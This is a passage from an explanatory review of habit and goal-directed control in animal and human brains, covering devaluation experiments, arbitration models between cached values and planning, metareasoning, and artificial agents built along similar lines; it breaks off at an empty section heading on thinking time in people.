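# Habits and goals in the brain as a guide to artificial agents that combine learned policies with planning

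## Habits, goals and the test that tells them apart

A habit is an action that a situation triggers because of past repetition or reward, whatever the action's outcome is worth now. A goal-directed action is one that an agent chooses based on the outcome it expects and how much it wants that outcome now. The two can look the same until circumstances change. A person walking home from work may turn left at a corner because left leads home, or because she has turned left there a thousand times, and on an ordinary evening an observer could not tell which. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe someone who has moved house. She can plan a new route from work, but if she is talking to a friend on the way, she may well take the turn to her old address.

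Psychologists have argued over habitual and goal-directed action since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly using evidence from experiments in which rats work for food. Neuroscientists now broadly accept that partly separate brain circuits produce the two kinds of action, but they disagree about whether the two processes compete for control, help each other, or form a hierarchy in which one directs the other.

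Many artificial agents also have two such parts. A program that plays Go, for example, may combine a neural network that proposes moves, based on what it learned from past games, with a search through the positions those moves would lead to. If the designers change the agent's objective, the search may use the new objective at once while the network still proposes the old moves. What the agent then does depends on how the designers have combined the two parts. Theories of the brain describe several ways of combining them, and most have a counterpart in artificial agents.

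### Two theories of what a rat learns

Edward Thorndike held that an animal working for a reward learns a connection between a stimulus and a response. In his view, the reward strengthens the connection but is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that the animal learns something more like a map, which includes what each action leads to. Some of his evidence came from experiments on latent learning. Once experimenters put food in a maze, rats that had already explored it without food learned the way to the food faster than rats new to the maze. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, note that it is hard in such experiments to control what a rat perceives as it moves about, and that navigation may depend on special mechanisms for space. Later experimenters therefore used a lever in a small chamber instead.

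The two theories make opposite predictions about a rat that presses a lever for food. If the rat knows that pressing brings food, and presses because it wants the food, then it should press less once it no longer wants the food or once the food comes just as often without pressing. If the sight of the lever simply triggers the press, neither change should reduce its pressing. Dolan and Dayan define goal-directed action by the same two conditions. The behavior must reflect knowledge of the relation between action and outcome, and the animal must want the outcome at the moment of choice.

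### The devaluation experiment

Outcome devaluation is the standard test of the second condition. Experimenters lower the value of an outcome and then check, before the animal can relearn the action, whether it performs the action less. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether they pressed or not. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

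In the devaluation stage, the experimenters gave one group of rats an aversion to the food that the lever had delivered, and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to the retelling in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the experimenters let the rats eat the food and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. They did this away from the training situation, so no rat ever fell ill as a result of pressing the lever.

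Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered nothing. The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill and had learned to avoid a food, so general malaise cannot explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson confirmed in a further test that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in whether the food they had come to dislike was the one they had earned by pressing. To press less for that reason, a rat had to combine two things it had learned at different times, that the lever gives this food and that this food is now bad.

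Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe a 1982 study in which Adams repeated the procedure with different amounts of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses before the devaluation pressed less for it afterwards, but rats that had earned it with 500 pressed just as much as rats whose food had kept its value. With more training, pressing had stopped depending on the value of the food, so by the definition above it had become a habit. Some researchers doubt that continued responding after devaluation is enough to identify a habit, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trace many apparent habits in people to devaluations that did not work.

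Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of training. Rats that can choose during training between two actions that earn different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long practice. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to start clips from two cartoons. One group saw both butterflies on every trial, and the other saw one at a time. The experimenters then made one cartoon dull by showing its clips over and over, and let the children touch either butterfly with the clips switched off. Only the children who had trained with a choice favored the butterfly for the other cartoon. Having to choose between outcomes therefore seems to keep an action goal-directed. Familiarity with both outcomes cannot explain the difference, because both groups had watched about ten clips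 of each cartoon during training.

### Why the test withholds the reward

Devaluation experiments depend on testing the animal without reward, which is called an extinction test. If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, a rat that pressed purely out of habit would get a pellet it now found disgusting and learn that pressing has a bad outcome. Its pressing would fall within minutes, and an observer would mistake the habit for a goal-directed action.

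*Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets and rats without one pressed at similar rates in extinction, when pressing delivered no pellets. When pressing delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) add that once a devalued food is delivered, extensively trained rats give up pressing for it about as fast as moderately trained ones. They also cite evidence that damage to the brain's goal-directed circuit weakens this adjustment, so a test with reward does not cleanly measure relearning by the habit process.

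All rats gradually press less when pressing no longer earns a reward, so a fall in pressing alone doesn't show that devaluation had an effect. The test therefore compares the devalued group with its control.

The test also depends on the animal learning that the outcome has lost its value. Balleine and colleagues review experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then fell ill. In the later test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. Robert Rescorla, using a somewhat different apparatus, found a decline even without this second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how far the action was from the reward. They trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, with the order balanced across animals. After the illness,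 rats that had not tasted the sucrose again performed less of the second action but not of the first. In a further experiment, the rats that tasted the sucrose again also performed less of the first action.

Drummond and Niv take the persistence of the early action in such a sequence as a sign of habit. But tasting sucrose away from the lever and chain reduced the early action, which should not have happened if the action were purely a habit. The rats may instead have been acting to get the sucrose, with an out-of-date estimate of how good it was. An agent that fails the test by pursuing an old objective may therefore be ignoring the outcome altogether, or it may be relying on an outdated estimate of the outcome's value.

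### Stored values and values worked out afresh

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to learn from reward which actions to take, has a more exact vocabulary. A state is the situation the agent is in. An action takes the agent to another state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward is a number that measures how good the immediate result is. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action there.

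Methods for estimating these values fall into two families. Model-free learning adjusts a stored number for each action after each experience with it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward the agent receives, s′ is the state it reaches, and V(s′) is the stored value of that state. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent got (the reward plus the value of its new state) and what it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects each time. To act, the agent only has to look up the stored values for its current state and choose the action with the highest one.

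Model-based learning stores a world model instead, that is, learned predictions of which states and rewards follow the agent's actions. Values come out of the model at the moment of choice, and using the model in this way to compare actions before choosing one is planning. A lookahead of one step is:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s′) + V(s′) ]

P(s′ | s, a) is the model's probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and R(s′) is the reward the model predicts in s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. A thorough planner finds V(s′) by looking ahead again from s′, and so on to the end of the task. A planner with less time may stop early and use a cached value for the state it has reached.

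Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), applied both methods to the rats' lever-pressing task. In their version, a rat starts in a state with no food. Pressing the lever leads to a state with a pellet in the food tray, and going to the tray from there leads to a reward worth 1. After enough training, both methods give the lever press a value of 1. If the pellet then becomes worthless, only one entry in the world model changes, with the final reward dropping from 1 to 0. A fresh lookahead then gives 0 for going to the tray, and therefore 0 for pressing the lever. The stored values for both actions are still 1, and the rat doesn't experience the pellet's lower value during an extinction test.

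The agent cannot correct the stored number even once it knows about the pellets, as Drummond and Niv explain. A cached value is a sum of expected future rewards, and the cache does not record each reward separately. If the press led to a pellet, then a drink, then a way out of the chamber, the agent would hold one number for all three and could not tell how much of it to subtract.

On this evidence, Daw and colleagues identified habits with model-free control and goal-directed action with model-based control. The match is close but not exact, because Thorndike's habit is only a tendency to respond, while a model-free learner stores estimates of value and picks the action with the highest estimate. Both are cached behavior, meaning that the agent looks up stored action tendencies or values when it acts instead of recomputing them, so both fail the devaluation test. Some artificial agents store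 values, some store a policy directly, and many store both.

### The fork example

In a smaller example, an agent repeatedly comes to a fork. During training, the left branch gives a reward of 1 and the right branch gives 0.5. The agent tries both often enough for its stored values to settle at those numbers, and its world model contains them too. Then the reward on the left falls to 0.25 while the right stays at 0.5, so the right branch is now the better choice.

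| How the agent values the branches after the change | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, before any new trip to the left | 1 | 0.5 | Left |
| Lookahead, new payment entered in the world model | 0.25 | 0.5 | Right |
| Lookahead, old payment still in the world model | 1 | 0.5 | Left |

In the first two rows, the cache still favors left while the planner favors right, which is the contrast that devaluation experiments are designed to detect. The last row corresponds to the rats that had not tasted the sucrose again. An agent that plans can still pursue an outcome that is no longer rewarding, because the reward values it adds up when looking ahead may be out of date.

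The cache does recover if the agent keeps traveling and collecting the new reward, at a speed that depends on the learning rate. If α is 0.5, two trips to the left lower the stored value of left to about 0.44, below the 0.5 on the right. If α is 0.1, the agent needs eleven trips. The agent has to make all of these trips to the worse branch, because the error that corrects the value of left arises only when it goes left.

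*Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which rats run up a central track to a similar fork and turn left or right for food. The rule for which turn leads to food changes without any signal. Early on, the rats hesitate at the fork and look back and forth. With practice they stop hesitating and run along nearly identical paths. When the rule changes, their paths become irregular and they hesitate again, until they learn the new rule and settle back into a routine. Mugan and colleagues take this as a sign that control has passed from habit to planning and back. The results suggest that an animal can move between the two kinds of control several times in the same place, but the task is not a devaluation test, because the rats discover the change by turning the wrong way and getting no food.

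### Two regions of the striatum

Researchers usually place the two processes in neighboring parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that receives signals from the cortex and helps select actions. They assign goal-directed action to the dorsomedial striatum, toward the middle of the brain, together with parts of the prefrontal cortex, and habit to the dorsolateral striatum, toward the side. *Motivational control of habits* identifies the corresponding regions in people and other primates as the caudate nucleus and the putamen. Much of the evidence comes from damaging one region and running a devaluation test. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press for sucrose on a schedule known to produce habits, then gave some of them an aversion to it. Rats with an intact striatum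 and rats with dorsomedial damage kept pressing, but rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less. According to Dolan and Dayan, dorsomedial damage has the opposite effect and makes habits appear early. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, seems to carry the prediction error of the model-free update to the dorsolateral region, though it also reaches the dorsomedial region. The division is not strict, since Dolan and Dayan also describe a maze experiment in which activity in parts of the human putamen followed values that only planning could have produced.

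### Three accounts of how the processes fit together

In the competition account, each process values the available actions separately, and the two valuations may differ. A mechanism called an arbiter determines whether cached behavior or planning controls the next action, and Daw and colleagues proposed that it selects whichever process is less uncertain. In the cooperation account, planning may train the cache, and cached tendencies may guide planning. Dolan and Dayan cite an experiment in which people behaved as though a model-based process had trained a model-free one during an earlier phase of the task. In the hierarchy account, planning selects goals or whole courses of action, and a habit is a learned sequence of movements that runs once it is selected. Balleine and Dezfouli defend a version of this view, and Mugan and colleagues describe a related one in which an animal plans over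 intermediate goals and uses stored chains of actions to get from one to the next.

All three accounts allow for persistence, which is learned behavior that continues after the objective it served has changed. They locate it differently, so for each account, and for each agent built along similar lines, one can ask which part still carries the old objective. At the fork, it might be the stored value of the left branch, the reward for that branch in the world model, or a practiced sequence of movements that begins with a left turn. Fixing one of these may not fix the others. For instance, entering the new reward in the world model corrects the lookahead but leaves the stored value at 1, so whether the agent then turns right depends on whether the lookahead or the stored value controls the turn.

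## Competition: two controllers and an arbiter

An animal can take only one action at a time, even when stored values favor one and planning favors another. In the competition account, an arbiter settles the conflict between these two processes, or controllers. Daw and colleagues proposed that the arbiter chooses between them based on uncertainty, and their model also explains why a brain would keep both.

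Daw and colleagues propose that the brain keeps both controllers because they are accurate under different conditions. The planner draws more information from every experience, but its calculations take effort and introduce errors. The habit controller, which caches values, learns slowly, but looking up a value is quick and adds no error. An animal that uses each controller where it is more accurate does better than one with only a single controller. Both controllers in the model pursue the same rewards, and the habit is sometimes the better guide, whereas some theories in economics describe an impulsive system that interferes with a rational one.

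### Comparing uncertainties

Each controller in the model produces a range of possible values for an action, with a probability for each value. The variance of this distribution, which measures how widely it spreads, is the controller's uncertainty. It reflects ignorance, not chance. If a lever pays off half the time and a controller has established that figure precisely, each press is still a gamble, but the controller is not uncertain about its value. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition*, restate the arbiter's rule in a form close to this:

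Q*(s, a) = Q_plan(s, a) if σ²_plan(s, a) < σ²_cache(s, a); otherwise Q_cache(s, a)

Q_plan and Q_cache are the average values that the two controllers give to action a in state s, and the σ² terms are their variances. The arbiter applies the rule to each action separately, so the value of one action may come from the planner and the value of another from the cache. The agent then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen.

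Early in training, the planner is more certain because it can use a single experience to revise the value of every action that led up to it. Suppose a rat presses the lever, goes to the food tray and eats for the first time. A planner can link the press to the food. A cache raises only the value of the last action, going to the tray, because the state that followed the press had no stored value when the rat pressed. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value of going to the tray is 0.5 after the first meal and 0.75 after the second. The stored value of pressing is 0 and then 0.25, although both actions are worth 1. Daw and colleagues gave both controllers the same initial uncertainty, and the planner was more certain early on in all their simulations.

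With more training both uncertainties fall, but neither reaches zero, because the model gradually discounts old experience in case the task has changed. The inaccuracy of the planner's search then begins to matter. A real planner cannot examine every possible future, so Daw and colleagues add a little uncertainty for each step of search. The lever press is one step further from the food than the visit to the tray. In the simulations, that extra step eventually made the planner's estimate for pressing more uncertain than the cache's, and the cache took control of the press while the planner kept control of the visit to the tray.

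The same reasoning explains why rats that could choose between two actions for two foods stayed sensitive to devaluation. Their experience is spread over more states and actions, and old experience keeps fading, so they never have much recent evidence about any one action. The planner makes better use of scarce evidence, so it stays in control even of the lever press. A single rule therefore reproduces both the usual effect of long training and this exception.

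The model has two weak points. The claim that actions close to the reward stay goal-directed rests on few experiments, and in the one that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the difference was statistically significant only when they pooled the intact rats with two groups that had brain damage. The shift to habit also depends on an assumption that each step of search adds uncertainty. Without it, the planner would keep control, because it always uses the evidence better.

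### Removing one controller

If the controllers work in parallel, an animal that loses one should rely on the other. The rats with dorsolateral damage did. Daw and colleagues also cite the reverse case, in which damage to the prelimbic cortex (part of the rat's prefrontal cortex) makes lever pressing insensitive to devaluation even after moderate training.

A third result gives the strongest evidence that goal-directed control persists after a habit forms. In rats whose pressing has become habitual through long training, damage to the infralimbic cortex, another prefrontal area, makes the pressing sensitive to devaluation again. The rats had therefore kept the ability to act on the outcome's value while the habit controlled their behavior. Some researchers suggest that the infralimbic cortex helps to arbitrate between the two controllers, because it is not classically part of the habit circuit.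 But the result would look much the same if the area simply supported habits.

The model also offers another explanation for why some rats needed a second taste of sucrose before they pressed less. On the usual account, the taste corrects an outdated estimate of the sucrose's value. Daw and colleagues propose that it makes the planner more certain of what it has already learned, so the planner takes control from the cache. If they are right, rats with a disabled caching system should not need the second taste, whereas on the usual account they still should.

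A more basic difficulty is that the arbiter needs both variances before it can compare them, so the planner has to run at every choice. Boedecker and colleagues point out that habits would then save no time, which leaves it unclear why they would have evolved. A rival theory avoids this problem by having the arbiter estimate whether planning is worth the time it takes before any planning starts.

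### Reliability from prediction errors

An arbiter can also rely on how well each controller has recently predicted events. In *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (2014), Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty developed such an arbiter and looked for it in the human brain. The arbiter evaluates the cache using the reward prediction error, which also trains the stored values, and the planner using the state prediction error. The state prediction error is one minus the probability that the world model gave to the state that followed, so a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.1. Computing it requires only one prediction, for the action the agent just took, and no search through possible futures.

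Small errors make a controller more reliable in the arbiter's record. The two reliabilities then compete to set a weight w between 0 and 1, and the value that guides the choice is a mixture:

Q(s, a) = w Q_plan(s, a) + (1 − w) Q_cache(s, a)

The two controllers can therefore share control in varying proportions. Daw and colleagues had allowed for a similar mixture, weighted by certainty, as an alternative to their rule that gives one controller full control.

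To look for such a mechanism, researchers fit the model to a person's choices, calculate its hidden quantities trial by trial, and search brain scans for activity that rises and falls with them. Caltech's announcement of the study, *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, names two regions at the front of the brain that seem to weigh the two reliabilities, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) again found the signal in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on both sides of the brain. Activity there followed the reliability of both controllers, and most closely that of whichever was more reliable on a given trial. The two reliabilities were only weakly correlated, so the region's link to one is unlikely to be a by-product of its link to the other.

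Other scans have linked brain regions to the quantities that such an arbiter would need and to the value it would produce. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reports that, in 28 people, state prediction errors correlated with activity in the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors with activity in the ventral striatum. The review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* adds that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks the weighted mixture of the two controllers' values.

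These findings fit the reliability model well, but they are correlations, and a region can track reliability without using it to allocate control. The region's role may also not be specific to habits and planning. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* describes overlapping activity when people weigh what they learn from others against what they learn for themselves. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) provides causal evidence. Disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex shifted people toward model-free choices, and disrupting the left impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. This shows that the balance between the controllers can shift within one person, but it doesn't identify the arbiter, because the disruption may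 have only weakened the planner.

### Artificial agents with an explicit switch

*A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* (Fard and Trappenberg, 2017) describes an arbiter for a simulated two-joint robot arm, which had 30 steps to bring its tip into a small target zone. One neural network, the habit module, learned movements from reward. Another, the planning module, learned which movement would take the arm from its current position to the target. It proposes a single movement without comparing alternatives, so it plans only in a loose sense. The habit module always controlled the first two steps of an attempt. From the third step on, it acted only if the last reward prediction error was below 1. Otherwise, the planning module acted.

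The experimenters trained 50 copies each of the arbitrated agent, a habit-only agent and a planning-only agent for 1,000 attempts. When the target moved to a new place on every attempt, the habit-only agent's success rate fell by about 20 percent. The arbitrated agent did almost as well as the planning-only one, even though its habit module was choosing more than 80 percent of its actions after about 300 attempts. This is a weaker test than devaluation, which changes the value of a familiar situation. Here every agent received the target's position as an input, so moving the target created a new situation.

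The arbiter clearly failed in a further test. Fard and Trappenberg showed the agent the target only at the start of each attempt and left it to estimate the arm's position from its own predictions. With varying targets, the planning-only agent stopped about 0.4 units from the target on average, inside the zone's radius of 0.5. The arbitrated agent had the same kind of planning module but stopped about 1 unit away, because the arbiter kept assigning steps to habits unsuited to working without sight. Fard and Trappenberg conclude that a better arbiter would suppress habits under these conditions.

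Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, adopt the reliability-based arbiter more directly. Their agents mix cached and planned values, with weights set by reward and state prediction errors. In simulation, four agents searched a 24-by-36 grid for a radio beacon, and the researchers measured how many steps the team needed as training went on, over 60 runs. The reward stayed the same throughout. Agents that combined cached values, a world model and learned reactions to radio cues improved fastest. The researchers did not compare agents with and without the arbiter, so its contribution is unclear. The world model also generates imagined experience for training the cached values, which could account for part of the gain.

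*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an arbiter for a different purpose, to make the behavior of virtual people lifelike. These agents carry out household goals such as preparing dinner. Their habit controller draws on 571 cue-action pairs that the researchers compiled from studies of human habits. A language model selects pairs to suit each character and gives each habit a strength between 0 and 1. When something in the scene resembles a cue closely enough, the associated habit becomes a candidate for the next action. The strength is not an estimate of reward, so these habits have no stored values.

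A second controller proposes actions toward the current goal, predicts their results with a world model, and scores all candidates, including the habit. The arbiter then picks the action with the highest total:

U(a) = w Q(a) + (1 − w) H(a), with w = ρ(1 − F)

Q(a) is the planned value on a scale from 0 to 1, and H(a) is the habit strength, which is 0 for an action that is not a habit. ρ is the character's general leaning toward planning, and F grows with stress, depletion and mental load. Suppose a habit has a strength of 0.9 but a planned value of only 0.3, and a rival action has a planned value of 0.9 and no habit strength. With ρ at 0.7 and F at 0, the rival wins by 0.63 to 0.48. If stress raises F to 0.4, the habit wins by 0.65 to 0.38, even though the planned values are the same. A new goal would change Q(a) but not H(a), so a strong habit could outlast the goal it served.

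Bao and colleagues measured this shift. Characters took 41 percent of their actions from habit in an ordinary state and 53 percent under strain. When the researchers removed F from the arbiter, the share was near 36 percent in both states. In a separate test, 94 human participants judged the agents more lifelike with habits than without. They preferred the agents to recorded human behavior 43 percent of the time when comparing written sequences and 46 percent when comparing videos. An arbiter that makes an agent lifelike may still choose poorly for the agent's goal, since people also act on habits that do not serve their goals.

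Some language agents switch to a planner when the fast module fails. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) builds on SwiftSage, an earlier agent in which a small language model trained on example solutions proposes each action and a larger one makes plans. The larger model steps in when the small one proposes an impossible action, when the agent stops making progress, or when the task calls for deliberate planning. The new version adds a memory of past attempts, a filter that blocks impossible actions, and a critic that suggests repairs when the agent is stuck. The researchers tested it on 30 kinds of school science task in a text-based simulation.

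The additions raised the success rate from 24 to 43 percent and cut calls to the slow models from 24.6 to 14.1 per attempt. When the researchers let the critic intervene up to six times per attempt instead of three, in a version without the memory, the average score dropped from 64.3 to 53.0. The triggers for switching to the slow models are a weakness when the agent's objective has changed. An action that can be carried out and still makes progress toward the old goal would pass these checks, so the fast module would stay in control.

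### The fork under an arbiter

The competition account predicts that an agent can have the new objective in its planner and still act on the old one, because the arbiter wrongly gives control to the cache. None of the four agent experiments tests this by lowering the reward for a trained action and checking whether the agent takes it less often, but the fork example shows what the rules imply.

Under the rule of Daw and colleagues, the planner should stay in control at a fork with the reward right behind it, because the search is so short. The cache takes over more easily if the reward lies several steps beyond the turn. Suppose the reward is that far away and the cache is in control after long training. Someone then enters the left branch's new reward of 0.25 in the world model, before the agent has gone left again. The planner now assigns right the higher value. An arbiter that goes by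 past reliability leaves the cache in control, because the cache has predicted every reward correctly so far, and the agent turns left. If the arbiter instead mixes the values from the cache and the planner, the agent turns right only when the planner's weight exceeds two thirds.

An arbiter that compares uncertainties could react sooner if the news makes the planner's estimate more certain than the cached one. But neither kind of arbiter takes into account how much the two valuations differ.

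Once the agent goes left and collects 0.25, the cache's errors begin to lower its measured reliability. Under a simple reliability rule, the arbiter keeps a running average of the size of the reward prediction errors and moves it one fifth of the way toward the size of each new error. It gives control to the planner whenever the average is above 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1 for the stored values, the first five trips go as follows.

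| Trip | Controller | Branch | Size of error | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cache | Left | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Cache | Left | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 3 | Cache | Left | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Planner | Right | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5 | Cache | Left | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The planner takes over after three disappointing trips, but the agent turns left again on the fifth. The right branch gives exactly the reward the cache predicts, so one trip there brings the cache's average error back below the threshold while the stored value of left is still about 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would make this worse, because the planner would never take over. The errors shrink as the cache relearns, so their average peaks at about 0.4, and the agent would keep turning left for the full eleven trips needed to correct the stored value.

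The state prediction error does not reveal the change, because the left branch still leads to the same place and only the reward is different. A planner with an outdated reward in its world model therefore looks as reliable as one with the correct reward. The outdated planner also favors the same branch as the cache, so no arbiter could prevent the first wrong turn.

The two faults need different repairs, and a designer can tell them apart by giving the planner full control and changing nothing else. If the agent then turns right, its planner already had the new objective, much as the rats with infralimbic damage still had a working goal-directed system. Lowering the cache's weight whenever the objective changes would help such an agent, but training the planner further would not. If the agent still turns left, the error is in the world model.

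## When planning is worth its cost

The arbiters described so far compare the two controllers by how certain or reliable each one is, without considering how much the agent could gain from planning. If two options lead to nearly the same reward, an uncertain stored value does little harm, and a long search to choose between them would waste time. Another theory of arbitration holds that the agent should plan only when it can expect the improvement in its choice to outweigh the time and effort planning takes.

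The main drawback of planning is the time it takes, because the world keeps changing while the agent plans. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, gives the example of a drone that plans while gravity acts on it. The drone must either spend effort to stay in place or accept that it will have moved by the time it has a plan.

### The value of a computation

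The value of computation is how much further thinking is expected to improve a choice, minus a penalty for the time and computation it uses. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined it formally in 1991 as part of a theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to think about and when to stop.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, describe thinking as a series of decisions. The agent has a belief b, a probability distribution over the facts that matter to its choice, such as the reward on each branch. U(b) is the expected reward of the action that looks best under that belief. At each moment the agent can either perform a computation c, which has a cost and changes the belief, or stop and act, which yields U(b). The value of the computation is:

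VOC(c, b) = E[ U(b_final) − total cost of thinking ] − U(b)

Here b_final is the agent's belief when it finally acts, and E is the average over the possible results of the computations. The total cost includes c and all later computations, which the formula assumes the agent chooses optimally. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value and act once no computation has a value above zero. A computation that could never change the agent's action is worth nothing, even if the agent would learn a lot from it.

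The exact value is usually impractical to compute because it depends on b_final. To value one step of thinking, the agent must work out which step should follow each possible result, and so on for every later step. This is itself a planning problem, often a larger one than the original choice. If the agent solved it before every action, the effort of deciding whether to think could easily outweigh the benefit of thinking.

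*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that an agent that chooses its computations optimally performs, on average, no more of them than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would do, on average, if it learned the true value of every action before choosing. If perfect information is worth 0.1 and each computation costs 0.02, the agent performs at most five computations on average. A single decision can still take many more if the results keep canceling each other out.

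The usual shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts:

VOC₁(c, b) = E[ U(b′) ] − U(b) − cost(c)

Here b′ is the belief after c alone. This one-step rule works well when each computation improves the choice by less than the one before it. It fails when no single computation could change the choice but several together could. Suppose an agent that goes left at a fork collects two rewards, while going right yields 0.5. Each reward on the left was 0.5 but has independently fallen to 0.1 with probability 0.2. If the agent checks one and finds that it has fallen, left is still worth 0.52 on average, so the agent would go left anyway. The first check therefore has no value under the one-step rule. But if both rewards have fallen, going right gains 0.3. If each check subtracts 0.005 from the agent's total reward, an agent that makes the second check only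 after finding a drop gains 0.012 on average from better choices and loses 0.006 on average to checking.

Hay and colleagues also prove that whenever the one-step rule favors further thinking, the optimal policy does too. But the rule often stops too early, so an arbiter built on it would leave some choices to habit when planning would have been better. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already shown that the assumption does not hold in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello used it and soundly beat a standard search method that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

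### Habits as a way to save time

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) uses the value of perfect information to explain when animals act from habit. In its model, the planner is slow but finds the exact value of any action it examines. The cache is immediate but, as in the model of Daw and colleagues, holds only a range of possible values for each action. The arbiter uses these ranges to estimate the benefit of knowing an action's exact value, so the planner does not have to run at every choice.

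An exact value is useful only if it changes the choice. Boedecker and colleagues write out the gain from learning that an action's true value is x:

- If the action currently looks best and x is below the value of the second-best action, the gain is the second-best value minus x.
- If another action currently looks best and x is above that action's value, the gain is x minus the best value.
- In all other cases the gain is zero.

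Averaging this gain over the cached range gives the value of perfect information for the action. Planning about one action takes time τ, during which the agent gives up an expected reward of R̄τ, where R̄ is the average reward it has been earning per unit of time. If a rat earns a pellet every ten seconds, it gives up a twentieth of a pellet by planning for half a second. The agent plans about an action only if the value of perfect information exceeds R̄τ.

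Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever-pressing task with 40 or 240 rewarded trials before devaluation. Early in training, the ranges of the cached values for the available actions overlapped widely, so planning was worthwhile. As the ranges narrowed and moved apart, the expected gain from planning fell, and the agents stopped planning after about 100 trials. After devaluation, the preference for the lever immediately dropped to chance in agents trained for 40 trials, while those trained for 240 kept pressing at first.

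Those agents later began to plan again. Pressing earned nothing during the test, so the average reward fell toward zero and the agents gave up little by taking time to think. The cached values of the actions also moved closer together, which raised the expected gain from planning. The model therefore predicts that an overtrained animal will start to deliberate again some time into an extinction test. It also implies that an agent is most likely to act from habit when it is earning well, because it then gives up more reward by stopping to think.

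The model offers a new explanation for why rats stay goal-directed when they choose between two foods. If the foods are equally good, the ranges of the cached values for the two actions keep overlapping, so knowing an exact value could always change the choice. If one food is clearly better, the ranges separate, and a habit should form even though the rat has a choice. The model of Daw and colleagues does not predict this, because its arbiter does not take into account how the values of different actions compare. An experiment with two unequal foods could therefore distinguish the models.

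### The fork with a price on planning

At the fork, left paid 1 during training and right pays 0.5. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that left has fallen to 0.25, and that planning would reveal whether it has. If left has not fallen, planning changes nothing. If it has, planning sends the agent right and gains 0.25. The expected gain is therefore 0.25p, and at a cost of 0.02 planning pays only when p is above 0.08. (The formula holds up to a p of two thirds. Beyond that, the agent would go right without planning.)

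An agent trained in a stable world might estimate p at 0.01. Planning would then gain 0.0025 on average, an eighth of what the agent would lose by taking the time to plan, so it never checks. This is sensible given its estimate, but once the left branch has fallen, the agent behaves like one with no planner. If it could earn twice as much per second elsewhere, it would lose 0.04 by making the same check, and planning would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 0.16.

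This calculation counts only the current choice. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that doesn't check will take the worse branch eleven times before its stored values recover, losing 2.75 in total. A check that corrects those values at once has a 0.01 probability of preventing that loss, so it is worth 0.0275, more than its cost. With a learning rate of 0.5, the values recover after two trips and the check is worth only 0.005. Counting future choices therefore matters most for an agent whose habits change slowly.

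### Thinking time in people

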